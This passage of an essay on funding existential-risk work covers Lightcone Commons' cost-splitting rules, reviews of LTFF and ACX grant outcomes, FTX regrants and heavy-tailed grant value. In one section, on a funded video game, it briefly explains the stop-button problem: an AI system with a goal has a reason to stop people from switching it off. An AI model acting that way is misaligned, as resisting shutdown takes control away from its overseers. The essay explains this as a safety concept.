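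A can also pay less without hiding anything. If it gives only $1 million through the platform and the other $2 million privately, the two funders split Alpha's first $100,000 equally. A's contribution to Alpha falls from $75,000 to $50,000, and B's rises to $100,000. This would break no stated rule, since funders choose how much to bring to each round.

Several of the platform's rules make hiding harder. By default, all funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order, and the software shows funders how they would split each grant. If A follows an evaluator who ranks Alpha highly, A would have to override that evaluator to avoid paying. B can see that it is about to pay the full $150,000 and ask A why. If A changes its order at the last minute, the other funders can change theirs. The round closes only when every funder has approved its own grants. If funders keep changing their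 orders in response to one another, Habryka can arrange a compromise or remove a funder.

But under all these rules, a funder can still gain by hiding its interest in a project. Nobody can prove that A secretly likes Alpha, and B's main threat is to withdraw its support from a project that B itself wants funded. The only punishment Habryka announced is barring funders from later rounds if they commit to grants and don't pay within two months. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on reputation, which may work among a dozen funders who expect to meet again every three months but would probably work less well among hundreds of new donors. Lightcone Commons describes its way of splitting costs as imperfect but good enough.

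### One enthusiast or a majority

The S-process lets one enthusiastic evaluator fund a project that everyone else would reject. Suppose three evaluators each give four projects a score out of ten, and each evaluator has enough money to fund one project.

| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
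| S | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Each evaluator spends their money on their favourite, so P, Q and R get funded and S gets nothing. A committee that averaged the scores, as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) did, would fund S first.

SFF tempers this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's. It accounted for $3.6 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. In 2024, it funded three projects that none of the tracks funded. One was The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, which got $97,000. In 2025, The Future Society got $336,000, all from the Freedom Track.

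The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 88 projects in 2025, and 30 of them got all their money from a single track. These were mostly small and together received about $4.5 million, or 13% of the total. Each track has several evaluators, so readers can't tell from the published figures how many of the 30 had only one supporter.

The case for this approach is that good ideas often look strange at first. Suppose a project is excellent, but each of 12 evaluators has only a 10% chance of recognising this. If they judge independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one will support it, but only about a one in 20,000 chance that a majority will. Habryka describes Tallinn's giving as intellectually diverse, and few committees would have agreed on all of his examples, which include legal rights for rivers, longevity research and a group that encourages people to have more children.

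The same rule exposes the S-process to the unilateralist's curse. If each of the 12 evaluators has a 5% chance of strongly favoring a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 46%, while the chance that a majority do is less than one in a million. Discussion should lower the 46%, because colleagues can point out the danger before that evaluator commits any money. SFF requires its evaluators to meet, but Lightcone Commons only encourages its evaluators to.

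Evaluators who object to an SFF grant can publicly disown it, and the fund marks the grant with an asterisk. In 2024 several evaluators disowned $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, all of which came from the Freedom Track. In 2025 at least two disowned $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. Both projects stayed on the list of recommendations. Tallinn, the donor, could have refused to pay, but evaluators cannot veto a grant.

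On Lightcone Commons, nobody can veto another funder's grant. Habryka can refuse to send money through the charity and the company he uses for payments, but the funder can then pay the grantee directly. He wants people who disagree strongly to share a platform, and vetoes would make that difficult. A determined donor could make the same grant without Lightcone Commons, but the platform makes a harmful project more likely to find that donor because each application goes to every funder and evaluator at once.

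Whether one enthusiast should be enough to fund a project depends on how bad a failed grant can be. A fund can afford many failures for each success if the worst result of a $50,000 grant is wasted money. But a project that might help someone make a dangerous virus or speed up risky AI development could do far more than $50,000 of damage, so letting a second evaluator veto it would be worth some delay. Lightcone Commons treats both kinds of project the same way, which I think is its weakest feature.

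### The evaluators' fee and conflicts of interest

Funders on Lightcone Commons normally pay 5% on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. Habryka estimates that a first round takes at least 60–80 hours, including getting to know the applicants, so that fee comes to at most about $330 an hour. Paying evaluators should ease the shortage of time that slowed the LTFF and Manifund's early regrantors.

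The fee depends on how much money an evaluator directs, not on what the grants achieve. Evaluators earn more when donors trust them, and that trust can come from fame and confident writing as well as from good judgement. The fee also discourages evaluators from advising donors to wait. An evaluator who finds only $1 million in grants worth making, and tells donors to save the rest of their money, earns a fifth of what they would earn for directing $5 million.

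Personal ties are harder to deal with. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement pointed out that waiving the fees on the fund's money did nothing about them. The commenter thought such conflicts were inevitable in a small field, and acceptable if people acknowledged them.

Many participants have more than one role. Habryka runs the platform, chooses most of the evaluators and is one himself. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.3 million for his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. Caleb Parikh is an evaluator and led two of the first round's funders, the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which planned to contribute about $2 million each. Two other evaluators, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which often receives money through the S-process.

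These ties don't show that anyone has acted unfairly. Soares was one of SFF's six Main Track evaluators in 2025, and that track provided only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million. However, Habryka's launch announcement doesn't require evaluators to stay out of decisions about their employers or friends. It relies on donors to read the evaluations and stop following anyone who seems biased. But evaluators can limit who sees their written reasons, and a donor with ten hours to spare may not know who used to work with whom.

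### Direct grants and the first round

Projects that can't wait for the next round can get a direct grant. A funder gives a grantor a regranting budget and decides how much checking the grants need before payment. Suppose the grantor pays a project $10,000. If the next round allocates $30,000 to the project, $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $20,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller, although the funder can refill some of it if the project came close to getting an allocation.

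This reduces the penalty for paying first. If A's grantor advances the $10,000 and A and B both support the project in the next round, A repays $7,500 and B $2,500, the same amounts as if both had waited. But the grantor's budget is replenished only if later evaluators agree with the grantor's choices, so grantors have some reason to avoid projects that nobody else will understand. The FTX Future Fund's bonuses for regrantors had the same drawback.

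Direct grants also matter because rounds are slow. A commenter calculated that applicants could wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that the average wait after the first round would be about two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average to two or three weeks. He expected only a limited number of direct grants in the first round.

At launch, Habryka thought funders would give $15–25 million in that round. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. By November the expected total was about $45 million. Habryka had promised recommendations by roughly 23 October, and by mid-November the platform had announced its decisions and published a report on what the round funded. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, individual funders can choose whether to make their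 own grants public. Evaluators can publish their funding orders, which name each project and show how much of their recommendation it received. That would let outsiders check later which evaluators had favoured projects that did well.

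## What became of the grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published long explanations of its early grants but no review of how they had turned out. In 2021, Nuño Sempere looked up the results of 23 of them for *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done this.

### An outside review of 23 early grants

Sempere, a researcher who works on forecasting, covered the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He deliberately kept the searches brief and consulted few other people. He counted a grant as a success if it achieved the fund's stated purpose for it or something similarly valuable. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts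 of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Unknown | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. How good that result is depends mostly on the six grants that Sempere found very little about.

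| Treatment of the six unknown grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Left out | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate" but didn't explain how he got it. The top of that range is close to the share of the money that went to successful grants (41%), and the range includes the share of the 17 judged grants that did better than expected (35%). But the range is too low to be the share of grants that met or beat expectations, even if all six grants with unknown outcomes failed.

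The grants with unknown outcomes probably didn't all fail. Sempere at first took silence as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The unknown grants were also larger, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000 for the rest, so the review is less informative about larger grants.

Chance alone puts a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 67% around the 48%, if we treat the 23 grants as a random sample of what the fund would have chosen in those years. That interval doesn't allow for mistakes in a quick web search or for the five grants Sempere left out. The 23 grants are also less than 3% of the 820 or more the fund eventually made, and commenters told Sempere that the fund had already changed a good deal by 2021.

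Sempere found the result a little disappointing, but thought it might show that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader, by contrast, thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The success rate can't show whether the fund took the right amount of risk, because a well-run workshop and a research breakthrough each count as one success.

He published two of his judgements of individual grants as examples and kept the rest private, because a bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because he might be wrong. Some LTFF managers saw the full version, and a few told him it was at least somewhat useful.

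One was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, though his figures give about 8 cents. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters and probably some advertising income, so the fund deserves only part of the credit. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap and rated the grant more successful than expected. He said its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he couldn't measure.

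The other example was $50,000 for Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for effective altruists and for "rationalists", people who try to improve their own reasoning. Sempere couldn't read its Russian website, so he wrote to the organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin. Matyuhin said the grant had kept Kocherga going until 2020, after which it supported itself. It had moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected, but he thought the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years earlier.

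### The scores ACX grantees gave themselves

ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander runs and named after his blog, Astral Codex Ten, has checked on more projects. It funds work on almost anything, including deworming drugs, land taxes and animal welfare. Alexander had planned to spend $250,000 on the first round, and outside donors added $1.3 million. According to his *ACX Grants Results* (2021), 656 people applied. More rounds followed in 2024 and 2025.

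| Round | Grants described | Total | For existential and other catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 | $1.65M | 5, worth $325,000 |
| 2024 | 33 | $1.31M | 7, worth $351,000 |
| 2025 | 39 | $1.65M | 7, worth $239,000 |

The last column is a rough count, based on the published descriptions, of grants for work on AI safety, severe pandemics and other global catastrophes. A few grants were borderline. By this count, about a sixth of the grants and a fifth of the money went to such work. The share would have been higher if Alexander hadn't passed the first round's AI applications to the LTFF. In *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), he wrote that he had mostly wanted to avoid AI alignment projects in that round too, but made a couple of exceptions. The results of ACX Grants are therefore better evidence about small, speculative grants in general than about grants for existential risk.

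For *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022), Alexander asked the first grantees to score their own progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. The average was 6.5. Of the 33 scores he published, 24 were above 5, four were 5 and five were lower, so 85% of these projects met or beat expectations by the grantees' own account.

That is far above the 48% in Sempere's review, but it doesn't show that Alexander chose better grants. His grantees rated their own progress after about a year, while Sempere, an outsider, looked for public evidence after at least two. Alexander suggested that applicants might have set their expectations too low, exaggerated their progress or really done better than expected. Several also had the good luck to receive much larger grants from the FTX Future Fund in 2022.

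Three years later, *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) covered 73 projects from the first two rounds. This time Alexander used no scores. He printed what the grantees told him and added comments. Some of the early scores look odd beside the later reports:

| Project | Own score in 2022 | Situation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software to check the design of drug trials | 10 | The team had switched to AI safety |
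| Manifold, a prediction market site | 9 | More than 150,000 markets, but little revenue |
| Open-source vaccines | 6 | Mostly fizzled out, in Alexander's opinion |
| A journal for unconventional science | 6 | Closed |
| Computer tutoring | 5 | Original plan dropped; some of the work led to a start-up |
| Research on how the brain represents precision | 1 | The researcher returned the money |

A team could earn a high score after one year for real progress on a plan it later abandoned. The drug-trial team said it had made its method about ten million times more efficient and had shown it to American and European regulators. Then, because of GPT-4, its members came to expect powerful AI sooner than they had before, and they left the field.

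About a quarter of the 73 projects sent no new report, which is close to the share of grants that Sempere couldn't judge. Many people told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folders. Some of the projects that didn't report were clearly active, including the Good Science Project, which was advising on reform of American science funding. Alexander found no trace of work on two others, a guide to achieving political change and a campaign against a law on runaway children, which together had received only $2,500.

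Alexander also tried to work out whether the first two rounds had been worth their $3 million. He estimated that the companies he had helped to start were worth about $50 million, and that an investor that early might own 5% of them, or $2.5 million. About one grant in five had gone to a company, so if the charitable projects had done equally well, an equivalent stake in them would be worth four times as much, or $10 million. He offered this only as a sanity check, and it can't support much more than that. Much of the $50 million came from one company, some of the valuations were old, and the calculation assumes that the charities did as well as the companies, which is what a donor would want to find out. He concluded that the results didn't make it obvious he should continue, but he was leaning towards doing so.

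Alexander did run another round, and *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, an acceptance rate of 6.4%. He described 39 of the grants, which averaged $42,000. They include $24,000 for software to check the customers of companies that make DNA to order, and $5,000 to generate several thousand novels in which AI behaves well, in case future AI systems learn from them. Two $50,000 grants went to projects led by people who evaluate applications for the programme, and an outside funder shared the cost of both because of the conflict of interest. Together these two grants make up 42% of the round's money for catastrophic risks. It is too early to judge most of the projects, since Alexander found that few from the first round had anything decisive to report within a year.

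### What the catastrophic-risk grants produced

Alexander's favourite result in this area began with a $90,000 grant to an Australian political operative who often commented on Alexander's blog. The grant paid him to spend a year promoting effective altruism. When Alexander announced it, he said he had "no idea what to do with him right now". The work grew into Good Ancestors, a lobbying organisation that received another $65,000 in each of the next two rounds. It gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate and said it was the only nonprofit to do so in person.

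*ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* credits Good Ancestors with getting Australia to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with organisations concerned with existential risk. Alexander thought this went a substantial way towards justifying the cost of all his grants. He estimated that the group had raised the government's attention to AI risk from the 50th to the 60th percentile of what he would have expected.

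The testimony clearly happened, but the group's influence is much harder to establish. Other governments also signed the international declaration, presumably for their own reasons, and Australia might have joined them anyway. Alexander himself noted that lobbyists may be better than scientists at sounding successful, and that politicians like to make people feel heard.

The other grants from the first round had mixed results:

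- **An AI safety professor ($5,000):** A doctoral student used the money to attend job interviews. He now leads AI safety research at a good university.
- **Biosecurity at Stanford ($100,000):** By 2022 the project had three graduate researchers preparing papers, including work on how companies could screen DNA orders. In 2025 the group said things had gone well but asked to keep the details private.
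- **Open-source vaccines ($100,000):** The group had designed a nasal Covid vaccine that about fifty people had given themselves, but it had no regulatory approval. Alexander later thought he should have foreseen that the project would struggle to get the vaccine into use.
- **Food supplies after a global disaster ($30,000):** The grantee, who was helping an organisation called ALLFED to improve its models, didn't respond in 2025.

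In the 2024 round, the organisers of an AI safety workshop received $40,000. They held the workshop and produced a write-up. A researcher received $30,000 to try to persuade the World Health Organization to use flu vaccines to prepare for pandemics. He went to its meetings, decided his plan wasn't feasible and turned to modelling the benefits instead. Alexander gave $32,000 mainly to support a new programme for journalists covering AI. A year later he couldn't find that programme, although the wider fellowship had trained its first seven people.

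Some of the clearest contributions to AI safety came from grants made for other purposes. Michael Sklar, who led the drug-trial project, went on to study how AI models work internally, including at Anthropic. A political candidate who received $10,000 lost the election and now works on AI policy at a think tank. A reviewer who compared these grants with their original purposes, as Sempere did, might call them failures or might count the new work as equally valuable. It is also hard to say how much credit the grants deserve, because Sklar's team attributed its switch to the release of GPT-4.

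### Five large grants from the FTX Future Fund

In June 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, Beckstead and colleagues named five of the largest grants and investments that regrantors had made. The five total $9.5 million, about 41% of the money in regrants of $500,000 or more.

| Recipient | Announced | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5M | Elicit, a research assistant meant to help people supervise AI by checking each step of its work |
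| Swift Centre | $2M | A director and a team of forecasters who would explain the reasons for their forecasts |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1M | A researcher and an assistant for three years, on AI policy and skilled immigration |
| Manifold Markets | $1M investment | A prediction market played with pretend money |
| Public Editor | $500,000 | Software and human reviewers to label misinformation and poor reasoning in news articles |

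The fund chose these examples itself, so even if all five did well, they would be weak evidence about the other 163 regrants. The amounts are also those announced, which may not have been paid. The grant to the Federation of American Scientists was for work that would have lasted until about 2025. If the fund was paying in instalments, the bankruptcy would have ended them within months. If it paid everything at the start, the bankrupt estate might have tried to recover the money.

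Manifold's progress is easier to follow because it also had an ACX grant, $20,000 that Alexander gave its three founders in late 2021. By the following autumn it had raised $2.4 million in grants and investment, according to *ACX Grants Project Updates*. If that total includes the Future Fund's $1 million, other funders and investors supplied about $1.4 million. Manifold survived FTX's collapse, and by 2025 its users had made more than 30 million trades. One funding round had valued it at $22 million, but Alexander warned that the figure was old and that the company had struggled to find revenue.

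Manifold's founders also started a conference, a shared office in San Francisco and Manifund, which now handles payments for ACX Grants. This is a remarkable return on early funding by most standards, but it is weaker evidence that the funding reduced existential risk. People use Manifold to bet on when advanced AI will arrive, among many other things, but the odds can reduce risk only if somebody acts differently because of them.

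Someone would need to trace the other four in the same way, by finding out how much FTX actually paid, what each organisation did with the money, and whether it could have raised the money elsewhere. Without that, the announcements aren't evidence for or against regranting. Ought's grant matters most because it made up more than half of the $9.5 million and because only it and the Federation's grant, of those listed, were aimed directly at AI.

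### What other funding the successes had

When EA Funds announced the LTFF's replacement, it said that many great organisations, projects and people had received their first cheque from the old fund, but it didn't name any of them. A first cheque also isn't always necessary, because if someone applies to three funders, the fastest to pay can claim the first cheque even if the other two would have paid a month later.

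The successes that can be checked vary a lot in how much they depended on one funder:

| Success | Early grant | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles's videos | $39,000 from the LTFF | Supporters and probably advertising |
| Kocherga | $50,000 from the LTFF | Its own income after 2020 |
| The AI safety professor | $5,000 from ACX Grants | Universities' usual help with interview costs |
| Good Ancestors | $220,000 from ACX Grants over three rounds | Not stated |
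| Manifold | $20,000 from ACX Grants; $1M announced by the Future Fund | Other grants and investors |
| Timaeus | $143,200 through Manifund | $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund soon afterwards |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 through Manifund | $2M raised beforehand |

Kocherga and Good Ancestors have the best claims that their grants made a difference. Matyuhin said that Kocherga would not have lasted until 2020 without the grant, although he had an obvious reason to credit his funder. Few funders would have paid an Australian lobbyist for a year before deciding what he should do, so the first $90,000 for Good Ancestors was probably hard to replace. The next $130,000 may have been easier to replace, since the group had results to show by then.

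When he received the grant, the professor was already at a leading university and ready to apply for jobs. Alexander's $5,000 covered costs that the universities wouldn't. He might well have got the post anyway, but a grant that small needed to raise his chances only slightly to be worthwhile, if his research turns out to be useful.

Apollo needed its regrants least, and Timaeus mainly gained time. The case that grants were needed is stronger for the LTFF's early grants than for its later ones. Few others paid for AI safety work when the fund began in 2017, as it noted when it closed, so an applicant rejected in 2018 had fewer other funders to try than one rejected in 2025.

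Alexander described the problem for companies in *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* (2025). He sends promising start-ups to professional investors. If they invest, the company didn't need his grant, and if they refuse, he should wonder whether they have seen a flaw. His volunteer reviewers made the same argument about charities in 2021, when they advised him to reject some impressive applicants because a more suitable funder would either support them or have a good reason not to.

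Taken literally, this argument would rule out almost every small grant. It assumes that the other funders see everything, have enough money and want the same results. Alexander replied that a company might be a poor investment but still worth supporting for its benefits to society. Another funder's support also doesn't prove that a project has enough money. Alexander gave $100,000 to Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology to improve the treatment of farm animals. It already had a grant from Coefficient Giving, but he thought it needed more.

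Small grants can also help people raise money from others. Alexander thought the most important effect of his first round might have been drawing FTX's attention to his grantees, since FTX then gave them more than he did. Several grantees told him that appearing on his blog had been as useful as the money, and a few found employees or advisers that way. But further funding counts as a benefit only if the larger funder chose well and the money arrived. One grantee, the Stanford biosecurity group, had FTX money for a legislative staff course in the summer of 2023, more than half a year after FTX went bankrupt.

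### Whether finished work lowered any risk

ACX Grants funds global health projects as well as work on catastrophic risks, and the health projects can be evaluated more fully because their results are visible. HealthLearn, which received $25,000, trains health workers in Nigeria to care for newborn babies. More than 11,000 have completed its course. An evaluation found that birth attendants gave better care afterwards, and HealthLearn used those results in a model to estimate that the programme was 24 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. Alexander estimates that it has saved between a few dozen and a few hundred lives. Although his estimate is rough and the grant was only part of HealthLearn's funding, each step from the funding to the lives saved can be checked.

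Work on far-UVC light is still at an early stage. This kind of ultraviolet light kills airborne germs, and installing it widely might stop a pandemic from spreading. However, the lamps produce ozone, which is harmful to breathe. Blueprint Biosecurity received $25,000 in 2024 to test a solution, and its researchers found that ordinary ozone filters reduced the problem. In 2025 Alexander helped fund a company that sells a lamp for developers and wants to make a version for schools and homes.

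The study funded by the first grant answered a real question, and somebody is building on the work. The risk of a catastrophic pandemic will fall only if manufacturers can make the lamps cheaply, enough buildings have them before the pandemic begins, and they work against the germ that causes it. Even an excellent study could make no difference if one of these conditions isn't met.

AI safety grants have even fewer measurable results. Miles's viewers might include future researchers, and the Australian government might write better laws because of Good Ancestors, but there is no equivalent of counting surviving babies. Alexander considered even successful regulation only an intermediate result, since its value depends on whether it prevents a catastrophe. He was similarly frustrated by a $17,500 study of public attitudes to trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The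 researchers published a paper that found broad support. Alexander trusted the people behind it, so he assumed it would make such trials more likely, but he found the effect hard to measure.

A finished project can also do harm. Alexander spoke to grantmakers who had funded a lobbying group that looked excellent from the outside. They worried that it had made things worse overall by taking attention from groups that might have been more effective. An evaluator who counted meetings with politicians or mentions in the press would have rated the group a success and missed this possible harm.

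Alexander has had to decide how much to pay for results. In 2024, Manifund let people buy shares in projects he had rejected, and he and several other funds might later buy the shares of those that did well. He had promised to judge the finished projects by the same standards as new applications, but he realised that this made little sense, because new applications have no results to judge. He considered asking his experts what the results were worth, or disguising finished projects as new proposals and seeing how much the experts would give them. The experts could compare their answer for a health project with an estimate of lives saved, but for a lobbying group or a piece of alignment research they would have only one another's opinions.

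## Why grant quality varies and how much can be predicted

A grant can fail even though the fund was right to make it. Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 10% chance of producing something worth $1 million and will otherwise produce nothing. It is worth $100,000 on average, twice its cost. Yet a fund manager who makes ten grants like this has a 35% chance of seeing no success, and a careless manager can get lucky.

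Outsiders rarely know enough to tell a bad decision from a good bet that failed. They would need to know what the manager knew at the time, how likely success seemed and what else the money could have funded. Two disputed grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) are unusually well documented, because a manager explained one at length when he recommended it, and managers replied to a critic of the other.

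### Harry Potter books for mathematics olympiads

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant to give students copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. The books were prizes for about 650 participants in the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad, at about $43 per student.

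Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, considered how the book affects readers, whether olympiad students were the right audience, and whether the team could deliver. He wrote that a substantial number of top people in his community had joined after reading it, including some of that round's grantees and grantmakers. The students were very able and hadn't yet settled on a university or a career. He called the team "the weakest link in the argument" because he didn't know the applicant and nobody had strongly endorsed him. But the applicant was working with two groups that had done similar projects, and Habryka thought the grant could do little harm.

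His evidence about readers was weak. He had noticed how many people who joined the community loved the book, but he didn't know how many others had read it and carried on as before. That number must be very large, since hundreds of thousands of people have read the book. It is also free online, so a curious student could find it without a grant.

The grant could still have been a good bet. If one of the 650 students became a safety researcher because of the book, the fund would have paid $28,000 to recruit that person, less than the average of about $34,000 it gave to individuals in the same round. To expect one such recruit, the fund needed only a 0.15% chance per student. But nobody can tell from experience whether the true chance is 1%, 0.15% or nearly zero, and delivering every copy on time wouldn't show which it is. People who love the book will guess differently from people who find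 it silly.

### The stop-button video game

In July 2022 the LTFF approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem. An AI system with a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If its designers reward it for being switched off, it may try to get itself switched off instead. The game was supposed to explain this problem to the public, scientists and engineers.

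Almost two years later, a critic looked for the game and found no trace of it. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it. The critic pointed out that Robert Miles had explained the problem in popular videos in 2017, and that $100,000 could have saved 20–30 children's lives or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations. The critic claimed to have found many worse grants, to people who made videos, changed careers or did independent research, but described only this one because it went to a company rather than an individual. The complaint therefore doesn't show how common such failures were.

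Habryka, the main evaluator, agreed that the grant was bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He still thought games were a promising way to explain safety ideas. He argued that most early projects by entrepreneurs produce nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good software engineer's time at market rates. He also said that money had been unusually plentiful in mid-2022, partly because of FTX, and that good projects had been extremely hard to find.

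The last point explains why the fund might reasonably have accepted a weaker project, but it isn't a complete defence. The LTFF had chosen to spend donations soon after receiving them. If it had kept the $100,000 for a year, it could have funded some of the better applications that it put on hold in July 2023. This criticism is partly hindsight, because nobody at the fund could have known that FTX would collapse. But one person who defended the fund's general approach guessed that the game was below even the low bar of 2022. If that is right, the managers also misjudged the project itself.

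People disagreed about what a finished game would have been worth. The best comparison is *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and which attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had started work on AI safety because of it, and concluded that a less successful game would achieve even less. Another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and thought that alone was probably worth more than $100,000. Other commenters said that anyone can invent a chain of events in which a game helps prevent disaster, and an equally plausible one in which it lowers people's opinion of AI safety.

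Another complaint was that the company hadn't produced a game. One commenter accepted that nobody can predict whether a game will become popular, but thought that whether it gets made shouldn't be a gamble. This seems right. Paying for a game that might not persuade anyone is a sensible risk, but a fund can reduce the risk of getting no game by paying in stages. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, said the fund hadn't done so here. He believed the company had put in the hours it promised, and he warned that agreeing on targets could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

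The critic also thought donors expected the fund to analyse grants as carefully as GiveWell does. The managers said bluntly that it did not, and Habryka told anyone who wanted that level of rigour not to give to the LTFF. Another manager said the fund's average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million, and guessed that the difference in effort per grant was even greater than the difference in size.

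The managers conceded that the fund needed more public review. Parikh said the fund had commissioned some retrospective work, was unhappy with the results, and should make trying again a priority for the next six months. Habryka said better public retrospectives would be near the top of his list if he had more time, but the fund never published any.

### Applicants other funders rejected, and applicants the managers knew

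A small fund can also get worse results than a large one because of who applies to it. Suppose 100 people apply to a large foundation, and 20 of them have good projects. The foundation recognises 80% of the good projects and mistakenly accepts 20% of the others. It funds 32 projects, and 16 of them are good.

The 68 people the foundation rejected then apply to a small fund whose staff make mistakes at the same rate. Only four of the 68 have good projects. The small fund accepts about three of those and 13 of the others, so about 20% of its grants are good.

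This happens only if the foundation rejected people because it doubted their projects. If it turned them away because their requests were too small, or because it had no time to read them, a fifth of the rejected projects would still be good, and the small fund would do as well as the foundation. Writing about a different fund, Parikh thought existing funders already had enough money that many of the projects they passed over had little potential or would do more harm than good. If Parikh is right, a new funder needs either access to different applicants or a good reason to trust its own judgement over that of the funders who said no.

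Personal ties can make grant decisions better or worse. In the April 2019 round, the LTFF manager Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. One had founded a software company with him and managed its engineers for two years. Zhu liked all three research plans and said he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with each researcher. He probably knew his former colleague's abilities much better than a stranger would, but he may also have found it harder to see that colleague's weaknesses. Readers can't tell which effect was stronger.

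Zhu's plan to have researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assess the work was a sensible precaution, but it wasn't fully independent because a MIRI researcher had also recommended one of the three. For two grants totalling $90,000, Matt Wage, another manager, relied on the opinions of people the fund trusted. Votes that look separate can amount to a single judgement when several managers get their information from the same few people.

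Managers rely more on other people's opinions of applicants when they lack time. Habryka was least confident about a $10,000 grant for someone to study AI before starting a doctorate. He had heard good things about the applicant but hadn't looked into them in detail, and he said he would have spoken to the applicant in person if he'd had slightly more time. He was comfortable checking less because the grant was small and the risk of harm was low.

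### What a low success rate means when results are heavy-tailed

Grant results may roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithms of the values form a bell curve. This is a natural model when a result is the product of several factors, such as how good an idea is, how well someone carries it out and how many people use it. The standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, measures the spread. A grant one standard deviation above the median is worth 2.7 times as much as the median grant if σ is 1, and 7.4 times as much if σ is 2.

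The best fraction p of grants accounts for a share Φ(σ − z) of the total value, where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area above it, and Φ(x) is the area below x. For the best tenth of grants, z is 1.28. Their share is 39% if σ is 1, which is Φ(−0.28), and 76% if σ is 2, which is Φ(0.72).

| σ | Share of value in the best tenth | Share in the best hundredth | Grants worth less than the average |
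|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 3% | 60% |
| 1 | 39% | 9% | 69% |
| 2 | 76% | 37% | 84% |

Nobody has measured σ for existential-risk grants, but medical research offers a rough comparison. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha collected results for 137,215 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The median grant led to 116 citations and the average grant to 291. A lognormal distribution with σ of about 1.3 would fit those figures, and the most-cited tenth of grants would then receive roughly half of all citations. The benefits of existential-risk grants could easily be more uneven.

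Suppose a grant counts as a success if it is worth at least what it cost. Three imaginary funds could then have these records:

| Fund | σ | Success rate | Average value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40% | $1.00 |
| B | 1 | 21% | $0.74 |
| C | 2 | 21% | $1.48 |

Funds B and C have the same success rate, but B loses a quarter of its donors' money while C increases it by almost half. Fund A succeeds nearly twice as often as C but only breaks even. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a fund takes clever risks or that it wastes money.

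A small sample doesn't help much because it can easily miss the best grants. Nuño Sempere's review of 23 LTFF grants had about a 79% chance of including none of the fund's top 1% of grants, assuming those were spread evenly over its history. If σ is 2, that top 1% could account for 37% of the value of all the fund's grants.

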